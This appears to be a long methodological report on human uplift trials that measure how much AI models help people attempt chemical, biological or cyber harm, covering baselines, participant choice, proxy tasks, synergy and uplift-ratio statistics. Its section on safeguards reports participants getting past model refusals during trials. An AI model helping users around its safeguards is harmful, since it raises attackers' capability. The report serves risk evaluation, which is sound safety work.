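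METR does not trust those estimates. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks the study understates the true gain and calls its data "very weak evidence" of the gain's size. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective too.

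Trials of harmful uplift avoid part of this problem because researchers usually set the tasks and keep each person in one group for the whole trial. METR is considering both practices for its own work, but warns that keeping each person in one group would make more people unwilling to join and make an effect harder to detect. There was little sign in Hong and colleagues' trial that people left because they had no AI. Twelve of the 76 people in the comparison group dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of the 77 who had the models. Over the eight weeks, the comparison group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, but the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. However, the trial excluded anyone who refused random assignment. Heavy users of AI may never have applied, and they could be the people who get the most from it.

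Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI use would not recreate the conditions of 2021. One developer in METR's study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have lost the habit of working unaided may do worse than similar people did in 2021, which would inflate the measured uplift. They may also have learned useful things from AI before the trial, which would reduce it. The comparison group in OpenAI's wording therefore gets harder to assemble each year.

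Researchers can let the comparison group keep whatever tools its members normally use, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical trial. They then don't have to police AI use, because an AI answer at the top of a search page counts as part of the baseline. Such a trial can measure what a new model adds to people's current tools, but not how much older models already help them.

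## The users tested and the access they are given

Uplift depends on both the model and the person using it. Two research groups can test the same model against the same baseline and report very different uplift because one recruited history students for an afternoon and the other recruited biology students for a month. According to an account published by METR, trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it.

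Researchers must choose whom to recruit for every trial, and this choice can change the uplift they measure. In a hypothetical example, a model raises the success rate on a task from 1 to 2 per cent for people with no training, from 10 to 35 per cent for people with a little training, and from 80 to 85 per cent for specialists. The uplift difference is 1 percentage point for the first group, 25 for the second and 5 for the third.

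### Training, practice and time

The studies define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the laboratory techniques they tested. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and 47 who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program.

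Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum because the main danger there was smuggling, which ordinary courses don't teach. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training on the grounds that they could not turn a model's instructions into action. This assumption is plausible, but the study did not test it. A patient beginner could also take a relevant course before using the model.

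Someone can be a novice in biology and an expert in AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience evaluating and prompting language models. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course in using AI before random assignment, though many participants never showed the models a photograph of their work. Gupta and colleagues asked participants about their previous use of language models and tried to spread experienced users evenly across the groups. Training everyone and balancing the groups both make the comparison fairer, but neither shows whether experienced users gain more from AI. To find out, researchers would have to report results by level of experience or randomly assign the training.

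Measured uplift also depends on how much time participants have. Participants in Gupta and colleagues' study had six hours to write a plan, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, scores rose over time for people with models and stayed largely flat for people without them, so a shorter trial would have found less uplift. Extra time can also reduce uplift if the model mainly saves time, because people without it catch up. For example, if 5 per cent of people without a model and 20 per cent of people with one succeed within a day, but 25 and 30 per cent succeed within a month, the uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 5.

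Gupta and colleagues told graders not to mark plans down for being brief, because the sessions were short and a real attacker might have weeks to prepare. This let graders overlook missing detail, but they still could not credit ideas that participants might have had with more time.

Researchers also have to decide whether people work alone or in teams. A team may gain less from a model if its members already fill the gaps in one another's knowledge, or more if one skilled AI user can help everyone else. Studying teams takes more participants because each team produces only one result. RAND, for example, had only 15 plans to compare from its 15 teams. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that even participants who are supposed to work alone may exchange information about the task if they know each other or share a room.

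### Tools, safeguards and motivation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's full ability out of it. In their position paper, Vaccaro and colleagues list several conditions that could increase uplift: training for users in how to use the model, added tools and set workflows, more computing time per answer, extra training of the model on specialist material, and repeated use. They want researchers to specify these conditions in advance and vary them where possible. Testing every combination of five conditions, each present or absent, would take 32 groups, so researchers have to choose the combinations that fit their threat model.

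Most earlier trials gave participants a single model. Zhang and colleagues provided several through one interface, so participants could check one model's answer against another's, as a real user probably would. Once an hour, they could also use a tool that searches the web and writes research reports. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with an AI system that used video, voice and text but had a less refined interface than public products. The interface made some of the participants' problems worse, so a trial run that way would partly measure the interface.

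If a trial leaves safeguards on, its result depends on both the model's knowledge and the participants' skill at getting past refusals. Turning them off shows how much the model could help someone cause harm if the safeguards failed. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The figure is too weak to support that conclusion, because it comes from a largely automated analysis of what participants wrote, and the tasks were test questions, many of which a model may have had no reason to refuse. Some participants may have mentioned no difficulty because they never encountered a safeguard.

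An attacker's motivation is the hardest condition to reproduce. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. Most people on Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were hourly staff with no reward for good results, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a roughly one-page profile of an imaginary attacker, including a life history and motives. This may help participants take an attacker's point of view, but it can't make them as committed as a real one.

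According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the right incentives may dramatically change how well participants perform. Determined people would not necessarily show more uplift, because determination also helps people without a model. Suppose 5 per cent of half-hearted participants succeed without a model and 15 per cent with one, while the figures for determined participants are 15 and 25 per cent. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio is 3 for half-hearted participants and 1.7 for determined ones. However, determined people might get more out of a model by questioning it for longer. Researchers could test how incentives affect uplift by randomly offering a large reward for success to some of the participants with a model and some of those without.

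### Novices or trained people

One reason to test novices is that they lack specialised expertise, which Zhang and colleagues describe as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. A model that supplies this expertise increases the number of people who could attempt to make such weapons. Gupta and colleagues add that most company policies are about whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, a description that does not fit experts.

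There are also far more novices than trained people. Imagine a country with 100 million adults without the relevant training and 100,000 with it, and suppose that one in a million people in each group would attempt an attack. That makes 100 untrained attackers and, on average, 0.1 trained ones. A model that raises each untrained attacker's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point adds as many expected successes as one that raises each trained attacker's chance by 10 points. A trial of a few hundred people could not detect a gain of a hundredth of a point.

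Critics of novice trials argue that trained people will become able to cause harm with a model's help before novices do. Trained people know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may be stuck on only one step. By the time a novice can complete a whole procedure with a model's help, specialists will have been using similar models for a long time. A company that waits for a novice trial to show a large gain may add safeguards too late.

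Past attacks give the critics some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had people with graduate degrees working in its weapons programme, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist. These cases make it unsafe to assume that almost no trained people would attempt an attack, though they don't establish how many would. A trained attacker might also do more damage with each successful attack than an untrained one.

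Another reason Gupta and colleagues give for leaving experts out is that their existing ability would inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful in a trial with a comparison group, because experts in both groups bring the same ability and it cancels out. If they can already do the task, the model can help them only a little, so the measured uplift will be small.

Which users to test depends partly on the task. A specialist may need little help to reproduce a known weapon, so uplift for known weapons matters most among people with less training. For a weapon that nobody has yet made, even specialists start from a low baseline, and they are the most likely to use a model's suggestions.

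According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The reviewers encouraged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to commission independent assessments.

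Expert trials are harder to run than novice trials. The METR account gives three reasons: expert teams are harder to recruit, success in novel research is harder to define than success on an established procedure, and potentially dangerous research needs more careful oversight. Experts also differ widely in ability, since one may have worked in a field for three years and another for twenty. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison on average, but this spread makes a real gain harder to detect in a small trial.

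One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. Half the experts start with the model. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their ten participants from outside science, who alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them. This design removes differences in background, but participants may use what they learned from the model in the task they do without it. It is also hard to find two novel research problems of equal difficulty.

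Trials that included people with several levels of training would directly test the critics' main claim, that trained people gain from earlier models than beginners do. If the claim is right, expert trials give better early warning. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, could compare the two groups for one early model on written tasks. Testing which group gains first would require repeating the trial as models improve.

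### The three arms and the synergy ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions, whoever the participants are: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people using the model through the interface they would have after release.

Uplift is the difference in performance between people with the model and people without it. Comparing people who have the model with the model alone shows what the people contribute. If they do better than the model, they are probably adding judgement or correcting its errors. If they do equally well, they may only be passing on its output, and if they do worse, they are not getting all the help the model could give. Comparing the model alone with people alone shows how much a person could improve by handing the task to the model.

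These comparisons are fair only if everyone gets the same task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' long tasks, the participants received the key published paper, while the models had to find the literature themselves. Refusals also counted as zero. For both reasons, the models working alone probably scored lower than their knowledge would have allowed.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a synergy ratio, S, to go with the uplift ratio, U. Let H be the performance of people alone, A the performance of the model alone, and HA the performance of people with the model. Then

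U = HA ÷ H and S = HA ÷ (the larger of H and A).

S is above 1 only if people and the model together do better than either does alone. In the invented trial from the opening section, the success rate was 18 per cent with the model and 6 per cent without it, so U was 3. The model alone succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, so S is 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45, which means people would have done better by letting the model do the whole task.

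Whenever the model alone does better than people alone, the two ratios are related by

U = S × (A ÷ H).

In the example, the threefold uplift equals S × (A ÷ H), or 0.45 × (40 ÷ 6). A ÷ H, about 6.7, is the uplift people would get if they matched the model's own performance, and S is the share of that performance they reach. A low S does not mean the risk is low, because people already gain threefold, and better training or a better interface could raise that towards 6.7 without any improvement in the model.

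S is much less useful for physical work. A language model with no robot can't handle laboratory equipment, so A is zero and the larger of H and A is H. S therefore equals U. A laboratory trial can still use an AI-alone condition for written parts of the work, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, but not for the whole procedure.

### Why people get less from a model than it can give

Research on ordinary tasks suggests that S is usually below 1. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever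 was better.

When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows this contrast, using the same AI accuracy and set-up for three tasks, two of which appear below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
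| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The AI gave people more uplift in spotting fake hotel reviews than in identifying birds, even though only the bird task showed synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. People were worse at spotting fake reviews than at identifying birds, so they had more to gain from the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are less accurate than an AI are also poor at judging when to trust it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

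The type of task also mattered. Combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did somewhat better than either alone when people created something open-ended (0.19), but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Writing a plan for an attack is closer to creating than to choosing, so the experiments with multiple-choice tasks may be a poor guide to it.

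Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, though only 171 results included the AI alone. People gained more from AI when they divided the work with it and when it explained its answers, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. People recruited through online crowd-work sites gained less than others, which is a reason for caution about trials that rely on them.

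All these links are exploratory, and the studies vary so much that the averages predict little about any particular task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes preprints and technical reports, where much of the evidence on harmful uplift has appeared.

For novices using a strong model, trusting it too little may be a bigger mistake than trusting it too much. On many of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the models alone outscored the novices who used them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About 83 per cent of those with models tried to verify the answers, but novices often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so they may reject a correct answer after checking it.

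*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording how people use the AI instead of formally testing whether uplift occurred. Such records can explain a low S by showing whether people asked the wrong questions, ignored good advice or never tried a useful feature. But they can't replace an estimate of how much the model helped, which a company needs if its policy depends on the size of the gain.

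## Harmless tasks that stand in for harmful ones

Researchers can't ask trial participants to build a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. Testing the harmful act itself, called the target task, would usually be illegal and could injure people. Participants who succeeded would also have learned how to cause the harm. Trials therefore use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require some of the same knowledge or skills. A proxy is useful only if its results indicate how much the model would help with the target task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that proxies do not always predict how people perform in real situations, especially when those people work with AI.

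The right proxy task depends on the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that helping someone build a weapon and helping someone steal one require different tests. Developers often ask experts which missing skill, or "bottleneck", stops attackers, and then test that skill. If the experts name the wrong bottleneck, a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe. For example, a model that can't help someone think up new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

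### What each kind of proxy leaves out

Knowledge questions are the cheapest proxy to run. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight task sets, six of which were made up of questions with short or multiple-choice answers. Such questions test whether a person can find or recognise a correct answer. Like benchmarks, they don't require the participant to decide what to ask, and the participant never has to act on the answer.

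Written plans test more, because participants must put the steps in order and notice what they are missing. Experts then grade the plans, but their scores measure how convincing a plan is, not whether it would work. Testing that would mean carrying out the target task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that there is a large gap between describing a biological threat and making one, especially for people without training, because the main barrier is often skill.

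Harmless laboratory work can test that skill. The Los Alamos study lists five requirements for a laboratory proxy, with safety first. The task must stay safe when a beginner makes likely mistakes, which rules out harmless ingredients that become dangerous when mixed. Hardly anyone should be able to complete it without the model, to leave room for uplift. It should resemble something the imagined attacker would do and use similar equipment. It should also divide into segments, each of which people can attempt even if they failed the one before. The results should come from measurements, not an observer's opinion.

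A task can be realistic but too easy. The pilot's task, getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, resembled work that an attacker might do, but most people without AI completed it with some help from staff. The researchers suggest keeping a realistic task and making it harder with a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. This makes uplift easier to detect, but some of that uplift may come from help with obstacles that a real attacker would never meet. A task can also be too hard. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people in either group completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real gain.

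Hong and colleagues kept their trial safe partly by using unrelated materials that posed little danger for each task, so the tasks never combined to make a dangerous product. This also meant that participants did not have to join the steps together. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They caution that their results do not show whether a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

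Leaving out a step can make uplift look too large or too small. Suppose a model raises success at the laboratory work from 10 to 20 per cent, 5 per cent of attackers can obtain the materials without the model, and the two steps are independent. A trial of the laboratory work alone would find an uplift ratio of 2 and a difference of 10 percentage points. If the model doesn't help attackers obtain the materials, success at both steps rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent, so the ratio is still 2 but the difference is only half a percentage point. If the model also doubles the share of attackers who can obtain the materials, success at both rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent and the ratio is 4.

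In cyber security, a common proxy is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which people or models look for weaknesses planted in a test system. Larger simulations copy a whole network, so an attack has to pass through several stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capture-the-flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks. The organisers usually supply the target and the goal, and there may be no defenders to detect and respond to an intrusion. Even so, a simulated network can resemble the real thing more closely than a laboratory proxy can, because the software and techniques can be the same as in a real attack. That realism is dangerous if the network's isolation fails, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

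Two biology trials with models from mid-2025 suggest that the choice of proxy can change the measured uplift considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on questions and coding tasks as novices without them (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in laboratory work, and an analysis they added afterwards estimated the uplift ratio for a typical task at 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trials also differed in their participants and scoring, so the proxies may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a prediction of the laboratory result based on the first trial would probably have greatly overestimated the uplift.

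### Scoring how similar two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose proxies more systematically. They present it as an example whose details still need testing. Experts would rate each task on 18 features: four about the thinking involved, six about fields of knowledge, four about resources and four about risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. For each feature, let p be the proxy's rating, t the target's rating and w the weight given to that feature. The formula for similarity is

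similarity = sum of (w × p × t) ÷ [sum of (w × p) × sum of (w × t)].

A logistic curve, which always stays between 0 and 1, then converts similarity into the chance that the proxy is valid:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity)).

"Valid" means that uplift on the proxy correlates with uplift on the target at 0.25 or higher. Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration and would estimate them from data in practice.

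The paper's worked example uses designing a procedure to make a harmless protein as a proxy for writing a plan to acquire biological materials that could be misused. It reports a similarity of 0.78 and a chance of 0.88, which matches the curve. However, nobody can check the similarity, because it depends on biosecurity weights that the paper mentions but does not appear to print.

With equal weights that add up to 1, the printed formula gives the example a score of 1.08. A score above 1 makes no sense if 1 is supposed to mean identical, and the target scores 1.18 when compared with itself. Doubling every weight also halves the score, even though the relative importance of the features stays the same. Cosine similarity, a standard measure based on the angle between two lists of numbers, has neither fault and gives 0.90 for the example.

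Even a cosine similarity of 0.90 is weaker evidence of a close match than it seems, because most pairs of lists made up of moderate positive numbers score high. An imaginary task rated 0.5 on every feature would score 0.92 against the same target. Subtracting each feature's average across many tasks before comparing tasks would reduce this problem.

The two tasks in the example differ mainly on the four risk features, and without them the cosine similarity rises to 0.99. A harmless proxy should differ from its target in risk, so counting those features penalises the proxy for being safe. But leaving them out makes the two tasks look almost identical, even though one requires knowing laboratory technique and the other requires knowing how to obtain materials.

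The curve also does little to separate good proxies from bad ones:

| Similarity | Chance that the proxy is valid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.78 (the paper's figure) | 88% |
| 0.90 (cosine similarity) | 90% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 1.08 (printed formula, equal weights) | 92% |

A proxy with a similarity of zero still has a 68 per cent chance of being valid, so almost any task would look acceptable.

The paper is inconsistent about how well a proxy must predict its target. The main text suggests an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that proxy results account for more than a quarter of the variation in target results. The threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25. In a simple linear prediction, R² is the square of the correlation, so this is an R² of only about 0.06.

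A correlation also requires many pairs of results, whereas the curve gives the chance of validity for a single proxy and target. Researchers could test the same proxy and target with many different models, but this would be expensive because each pair of uplift results would take two trials. They would need about 125 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero, or about 30 pairs for a correlation of 0.5.

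Real attacks involve many tasks, and the reviewer on PREreview wants researchers to measure help with planning and troubleshooting as well as the final output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest extending their score to sets of tasks by averaging the similarity between every proxy and every target, but an average can hide a missing step. Suppose an attack has three steps, and similarity is 1 between matching tasks and 0.2 between different ones. Three proxies that each match a different step have an average similarity of 0.47, but so do three copies of a proxy for the first step, which leave the other two steps untested.

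These faults are in an illustration and most can be fixed, so they don't refute the general idea. A shared set of ratings would let researchers compare proxies across studies instead of inventing new ones each time.

### Validating a proxy without the target

To validate a proxy, researchers have to measure uplift on both the proxy and the target, but they use proxies because they can't run trials on the target. This is the main problem, and better formulas would not solve it.

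Vaccaro and colleagues propose starting with tasks that researchers are allowed to test. Researchers would check that a proxy predicts results on similar but distinct tasks, within a range of similarity set in advance, before using it to draw conclusions about less similar, harmful ones. This would at least expose proxies that don't predict results on any other task. For example, researchers could check whether uplift on questions about a harmless laboratory procedure predicts uplift on written plans for it, and whether uplift on the plans predicts uplift in the laboratory.

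Some harmful tasks are also less off-limits to researchers than others. The target task in the worked example is writing a plan, and Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of past studies includes trials in which Anthropic had participants draft plans of that general kind. Researchers could therefore test the harmless task against its target in this case, but a plan is itself only a proxy for an attack.

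Estimating uplift in a real attack from results on harmless tasks still requires judgement, because harmful tasks may differ from all the permitted ones in the same ways. For example, a harmless procedure may have good public tutorials, while a harmful one may have few. People without a model would then do worse on the harmful task, leaving more room for uplift, but the model might also know less about it. An attacker also has to avoid attention and get past the model's safeguards. Even if results on one harmless task predict results on another, that does not show how these differences affect uplift.

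### Ethics review and secrecy

Harmless tasks can still put participants at risk, particularly beginners in a laboratory. Ethics boards approved both the Los Alamos pilot and the trial by Hong and colleagues, and participants gave written consent and completed safety training. The Los Alamos researchers note that studies without US federal funding may not need formal review, but they recommend it anyway to establish legitimacy. Their advice is especially relevant to AI companies that pay for their own trials.

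An ethics board mainly protects participants, but the danger from publishing a sensitive result is to everyone else. Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on this board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but the industry had a say in the decision to publish. The researchers released their preregistration, statistical plan and analysis code.

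Companies often disclose much less. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, eight of them by AI companies. Only one had public data. Four did not give the number of participants, and four reported that a result was not significant without giving its size. There are good reasons to withhold detailed tasks and model answers, which might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how the number of participants could help one.

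Secrecy makes results difficult to check. If two trials produce different results and their tasks are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the models, the participants or the tasks caused the difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Vaccaro and colleagues want such institutes to review trial plans before data collection and store them in repositories with controlled access. An outside reviewer can then catch a badly designed task, but to replicate the trial, another team must run it with the same task and model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that even a detailed report may not make this possible when a company used a private version of its model.

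Some tasks also have to stay private so that participants can't look up the answers. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to publish their task ratings and similarity scores so that others can build on them. But an attacker could learn what to practise from a public list of the harmless exercises most similar to a particular attack, so access to the scores for the most dangerous targets might need to be restricted too.

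## Turning results into an uplift figure

Researchers usually combine a trial's results into a single figure. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the uplift ratio, U = HA ÷ H, where HA is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. The main alternative is the uplift difference, D = HA − H.

The two figures can disagree about where a model is more dangerous, as these invented results show:

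| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1% succeed | 5% succeed | 5 | 4 points |
| Task B | 40% succeed | 80% succeed | 2 | 40 points |

The model's uplift is larger on task A when measured as a ratio, but ten times larger on task B when measured as a difference. If the tasks are equally harmful and 1,000 people attempt each, the model adds 40 successes on A and 400 on B, so the difference better reflects the extra harm. The ratio is more informative when success is very rare. A rise from one in a million to five in a million is only 0.0004 percentage points, but it means five times as many successful attacks.

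The ratio U also has an upper limit of 1 ÷ H, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. On task B, the limit is 2.5. A rule that requires action when U reaches 5 could never apply to a task that more than a fifth of people can complete without the model, however much the model helps.

Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. It is 5.2 for task A and 6.0 for task B, which reverses the order given by U. From a baseline success rate of 50 per cent, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to only 67 per cent, though readers often mistake it for a doubling of the rate.

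Gupta and colleagues used a difference, whose main weakness is that it can be small even when the ratio is large. Their study required a gain of at least a tenth of the scale, which meant 10 percentage points where experts estimated a plan's chances as a probability. For biological plans written with the model, one of the experts' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 per cent. Even if the estimate without the model had been zero, the gain would have been only 2.6 points, too small to meet the requirement however large the ratio was.

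Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing H and HA, from which anyone can calculate the other figures. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to report both alongside the ratio.

### Scores from graders

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that because U has no unit, it allows meaningful comparisons between tasks and studies, whether the underlying measure is accuracy, items processed per minute or a subjective quality score. This holds for items per minute, where zero means that nothing got done. But a grader's score has no natural zero, so a ratio of two scores means little. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

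Suppose graders score the same two sets of plans in three ways:

| Scoring scheme | Without the model | With the model | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| The same scale, numbered 1 to 11 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0 to 10, plus 5 marks for easy items that everyone gets right | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |

The model's help is the same in every row, but U falls from 2.0 to 1.3. The difference stays at 2 points. As a share of the scale, it is 20 per cent in the first two rows and 13 per cent in the last, so renumbering does not affect a rule like the one Gupta and colleagues used, but adding easy marks does. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, as Hedges' g does, solves both problems but makes the same gain look larger among participants of similar ability than among a mixed group.

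This weakens the claim that uplift ratios can be compared across studies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 1.5 on drafting plans and 1.32 on a virus-reconstruction task, both from Anthropic. These figures don't show whether the model helped less with the virus task or whether that task's scoring scheme had more easy marks.

U is a ratio of scores, so it doesn't measure how much more likely a plan is to succeed. If a plan works only with a score above 80, a rise from 20 to 50 gives a U of 2.5 but the plan still fails. A rise from 75 to 85 makes the plan work, even though U is only about 1.1.

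Some of these ratios also come from very few people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes an Anthropic trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded against a detailed rubric. Suppose such a trial had nine people in each group, and scores had a standard deviation of 40 per cent of their group's average. An observed ratio of 2 would then have a 95 per cent interval from about 1.3 to 3.0.

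### When nobody succeeds without the model

If nobody in the baseline group succeeds, H is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned an incapable person into a real threat, and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. A model that makes an impossible task possible does deserve more scrutiny than one that makes a difficult task easier, but zero successes in a small group do not show that the task was impossible without the model.

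With groups the size of those in the Active Site trial, one success among the 77 people with the model and none among the 76 without it would trigger the flag. But if the model had no effect and only one of the 153 people succeeded, there would be a 50.3 per cent chance that this person was in the model group, so the result is very weak evidence that the model helped.

False flags would also be common. Suppose the true success rate is 1 per cent with or without the model. There is then a 47 per cent chance that nobody in the baseline group succeeds and a 54 per cent chance that at least one person in the model group does, so a model that adds nothing would trigger the flag in about a quarter of trials. With groups of this size, the model group would need five successes against none in the baseline group for the probability of such a one-sided result by chance alone to fall below 5 per cent.

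The flag also treats one success in 77 and 70 successes in 77 alike, since U is infinite in both cases. The difference in success rates distinguishes them. For one success against none, it is 1.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3.6 to 7.0. Researchers who prefer a ratio can keep it finite with a common correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to each group. For the same results, this gives a ratio of about 3, with an interval from 0.1 to more than 70.

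Bayesian analysis is another option. It starts from a range of values that seem plausible before the trial and updates it with the results. If every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible for each group at the start, one success in the group with the model and none in the group without it give a 75 per cent probability that the model helped at all.

Hong and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian model because so few people completed their core sequence. The model treated the five laboratory tasks as related, so that results on tasks many people completed could inform the estimates for tasks few completed. It also allowed for differences in skill between participants. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without AI, which gives a raw ratio of 0.79. The Bayesian estimate was 1.32, with a 78 per cent probability that the true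 ratio was above 1.

The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because people with AI did better on most of the individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that an effect on one task is evidence about the effects on the others. This assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends on it. They also did this analysis after seeing the results. Other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

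### How steps combine

A harmful project usually has several steps, and small gains on each step multiply. Suppose a project has five independent steps and people have a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. Then 3.1 per cent of people (0.5⁵) complete the whole project. If a model raises the chance to 60 per cent on every step, 7.8 per cent (0.6⁵) complete it. The uplift ratio is 1.2 on each step but 2.5 for the project. The difference in success rates is 10 percentage points on each step but less than 5 for the project.

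If we add a sixth step that only 2 per cent of people complete and that the model can't help with, the model raises the success rate for the whole project from about 6 in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000. The ratio is still 2.5, but nearly everyone fails. Even if the model made success at the other five steps certain, which would raise the ratio to 32, only 2 per cent of people would complete the project.

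A model that helped with the sixth step would change the total much more. Raising success on that step from 2 to 20 per cent would multiply the number of successes by ten. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that AI companies add warning levels below their highest thresholds, based on whether a model reduces such bottlenecks.

Multiplying the success rates for each step assumes that people who complete one step are no more likely than others to complete the next. In practice, a careful or skilled person is likely to do better on all of them. If the same people succeeded at every step, half would complete all five without the model and 60 per cent would with it, so the ratio for the project would be only 1.2. The true figure probably lies between 1.2 and 2.5.

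When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that people without AI would complete the three core tasks at rates of 53, 58.5 and 42 per cent, which multiply to 13 per cent. They also assumed a moderate correlation between success at two of the tasks, which raised the expected rate for the whole sequence to 18.8 per cent. The same method gave 40.4 per cent for people with AI. The expected uplift ratio was therefore about 2.1, compared with 2.4 from simple multiplication.

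### The average and the best performers

An average score can hide the people who matter most, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose only plans that score above 70 out of 100 are dangerous. Scores follow a bell curve, and people without a model average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, so about 1 in 740 writes a dangerous plan. The table compares two models:

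| | Average score | Standard deviation | U | Share above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 10 | – | 1 in 740 |
| Model that helps some people and misleads others | 40 | 20 | 1.0 | 1 in 15 |
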